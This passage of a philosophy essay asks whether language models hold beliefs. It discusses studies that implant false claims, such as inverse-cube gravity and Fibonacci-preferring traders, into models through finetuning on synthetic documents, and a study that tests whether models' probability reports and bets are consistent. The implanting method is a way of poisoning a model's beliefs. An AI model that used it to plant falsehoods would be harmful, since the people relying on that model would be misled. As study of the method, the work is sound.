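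Pretence isn't a good description of what the training produced. The researchers told a model without this training to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on direct questions but often gave the claim up when they asked it to examine its reasoning, or when a false answer would have hurt someone. For claims in the middle two grades, the model trained on documents was much more likely to keep to its answer even when this would cause harm.

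### Why it takes a whole world

Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true, and all 40,000 documents drew on it. They explain that a single sentence would leave the model writing the documents to work out what else was true in that world, and it may reach a different answer each time. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year might have a different length, or something might keep it the same.

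One claim was that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match the Fibonacci sequence. The description names a researcher who discovered this in 2018, an institute in Oxford that confirmed it from 14 million trades, and a Swiss hedge fund that used it to improve its predictions by 23%. When someone asked the trained model which courses a finance degree should require, it recommended psychology and cited all three. The description already contained the kind of supporting details that the surgeon's patient had to invent, such as Alfonso and his taxi.

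AlphaEdit was given the same related claims, which counts against a holist who might say the claim became a belief because enough others accompanied it. The whole description was split into single sentences and inserted one by one, and giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably improve the results. The researchers found that a short edit, such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", contained too little context for the model to connect it with the others, while a longer one made it unclear which words the method should link. So inserting many sentences about Kansas into a model doesn't by itself produce a connected set of beliefs about Kansas. Similarly, Mrs. T might have been no better off if her doctors had been able to restore her twenty beliefs about McKinley as twenty separate recitations.

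Another experiment shows that a claim's connections can vary while the direct answer stays nearly the same. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how different they were from each other. At one extreme, all were rewordings of the original description. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at using the claim in practical tasks and in estimates of related quantities.

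This is stronger evidence for partial belief than an average score is. Two models can give the false temperature for cakes about equally often when asked, while only one of them takes it into account in a bakery's budget. The other model is like the student who is certain that boron is an element but can conclude hardly anything from it. A dispositionalist can say that this model believes the claim less fully but no less confidently. An atomist can reply that both models have the whole belief and one is better at using it, as Carruthers says of animals with poor working memory. The experiment shows that a claim's connections to other claims can vary while the direct answer stays the same, but it doesn't show that those connections give the claim its content.

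Inserting a well-connected claim also doesn't require large changes throughout the model. The researchers tried restricting training to rank-one changes, a very small kind of adjustment. With this restriction, one pass through the documents worked much less well than the usual method, but ten passes worked about as well. Presumably the model already had most of the connections it needed, and training only had to change how it used them.

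Plausible claims were also much easier to implant. The researchers measured how likely the original model was to choose each false claim over the true one. For most of their tests, this likelihood accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims. The model's other beliefs seem to affect how easily a new one can be implanted, which fits Quine's thesis about evidence better than holism about the mental. If Ruth has good reasons to think that the fridge is empty, it will be hard to convince her that there is beer in it, whether or not her other beliefs help determine what "beer" means to her.

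### Gravity with the wrong exponent

The gravity claim is the best example of a state that passes some tests and fails others. According to Newton's law, the force F between two masses m₁ and m₂ depends on the distance r between them and on a constant G:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The implanted law replaces r² with r³. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. The Moon is about sixty times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are, so the Earth's pull on a kilogram there is about 1/3,600 of its pull on one here. Under the false law it would be about 1/216,000.

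After training on documents, Llama used the false law to solve physics problems. The law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Models trained on egregious claims were also much less likely to stand by those claims when the researchers showed them full descriptions of the true world and the false one and asked which was right.

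Moderate confidence that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't explain the model's behavior. If the model thought the inverse cube and inverse square laws were about equally likely, we would expect it to mention both when solving a problem, not to use one and later reject it. Schwitzgebel could say much the same about this model as he says about Juliet, who defends racial equality when she considers the question but relies on something else when she grades. The model matches an identifiable part of the profile for believing each law.

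A critic of graded belief can describe the case without partial beliefs. Training on the documents gave the model a second law but may not have removed Newton's, which presumably appeared many times in the original training data. The model would then have stored both laws, using one to solve physics problems and the other when asked for criticism. To test this, researchers would have to find a separate representation of each law inside the model and show that each controls the answers in one setting. The probes used here don't show that, because they only classify whole statements as true or false.

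The case is also awkward for Dennett. He says that if the surgeon's patient catches himself and denies having a brother, the surgeon hasn't given him a belief. The gravity model also corrects itself without learning anything new about the subject. But the patient had only mentioned a brother, while the model had been using the false law in calculations. It seems wrong to say that the model had nothing like a belief, and Dennett wanted the word "sorta" for cases like this.

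Failing a test of robustness doesn't always count against a belief, as Ruth's reaction to the empty shelf shows. Slocum and colleagues treat it as a sign of belief when a model holds on to an implanted claim against good arguments, whereas many philosophers think that a state must respond to evidence to be a belief. Dropping a claim suggests that it was never much of a belief only if nobody has offered new evidence.

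The trained models respond to evidence strangely. The researchers put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was written to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when a trained model seemed to find the truth through a web search, it often gave up the implanted claim. For most kinds of claim, an unedited model was misled about as easily by a false search result. Someone who thinks beliefs must respond to evidence could conclude that the implanted claims aren't beliefs, but would then have to consider saying the same about everything else a model learns from text.

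The main limitation of belief depth as a measure is that it can rank a model's states by how much they resemble each other but can't establish whether any of them are beliefs. Slocum and colleagues compare implanted claims with what the model learned in its original training, which they call genuine knowledge. If the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain, then a false claim that behaves in the same way is probably a belief too. But if Searle is right that a computer has only as-if intentionality, implanting a claim more deeply brings it no closer to being a belief.

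The models in these experiments are no longer among the most capable. Larger models held implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The method worked best on GPT-4.1, the most capable model the researchers tried. But they warn that future models may learn to question what their training has taught them.

### One number and sixteen answers

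Smolin and Wilder included newer models, among them two versions of GPT-5.6, and didn't implant any beliefs. They asked whether a model's answers to many different questions about one uncertain matter fit together well enough for an observer to explain them all with a single number.

They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's medical details and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and had to judge one of the players. In the third, it had to predict which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

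For each case they asked for 16 answers. Three were reports of how likely something was, such as a probability between 0 and 1. The other 13 were decisions, some of which took the form of bets. For example, the model might gain 9 points if a patient had kidney disease and lose 1 if not. If r is the number of points it could gain, it should accept the bet when its confidence is above 1/(r + 1). A model that was 15% confident that the patient had the disease should answer as follows:

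| Gain if the patient has the disease | Confidence needed | Average result at 15% confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 5% | +2.00 | Accept |
| 9 points | 10% | +0.50 | Accept |
| 4 points | 20% | −0.25 | Decline |
| 2 points | 33.3% | −0.55 | Decline |

The same choices also appeared in other questions with different wording. In one, the model was to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In another, missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy person.

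Smolin and Wilder call the single number z and allow for some randomness in the model's decisions. If P is the chance that the model says yes to a particular question, they assume that:

log(P/(1 − P)) = α + β log(z/(1 − z))

β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. α sets how readily the model says yes to that question, and β sets how sharply its answer depends on z. After estimating α and β from some of the cases, they inferred z in new cases from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the reports from the decisions.

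They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction put two cases in the right order when the model answered them differently. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. The less capable models' decisions also depended more on wording, and these models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice that wasn't called a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the other evidence combined.

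The number z measures the model's confidence, not the degree to which it believes something. How well one number fits all the model's answers bears on whether it believes anything. A model with a z of 0.5 might answer every question exactly as someone with that confidence should. There would be less reason to credit a model with any view about the patient if its z were 0.95 but it took bets almost at random.

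The fit can be better or worse, so an interpretationist could say that weak models are believers to a lesser extent than strong ones. But it isn't always clear whether the believer is the model or a single conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for probabilities several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the models' answers to a single case came from which piece of reasoning they had just produced. A probability given after one piece of reasoning was therefore a weaker guide to decisions made after another, which supports treating each conversation as having some opinions of its own.

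The study bears on one part of holism, Davidson and Dennett's claim that an interpreter must attribute beliefs and aims together. Nobody could predict from a model's confidence whether it will accept a bet without also assuming that it is trying to win points. Smolin and Wilder include this goal in the question, so they attribute both a belief and an aim. But they don't test whether a model's opinion about a patient depends on other beliefs about kidneys. A model could bet consistently on kidney disease while understanding it as poorly as the girl understands doctors.

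Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The sceptic could point to a spreadsheet that calculates one risk score for each patient from age, weight and blood pressure, and compares that score with whatever threshold the question sets. One number would predict its answers perfectly, yet hardly anyone would say that the spreadsheet believed the patient was ill. Its answers are reliable but few, like the thermostat's. The strongest models also did well on werewolves and social science, and predictions stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula in two domains and applied it to the third. A defender of graded belief can say that the spreadsheet lacks this range, though the sceptic may ask how much range would be enough.
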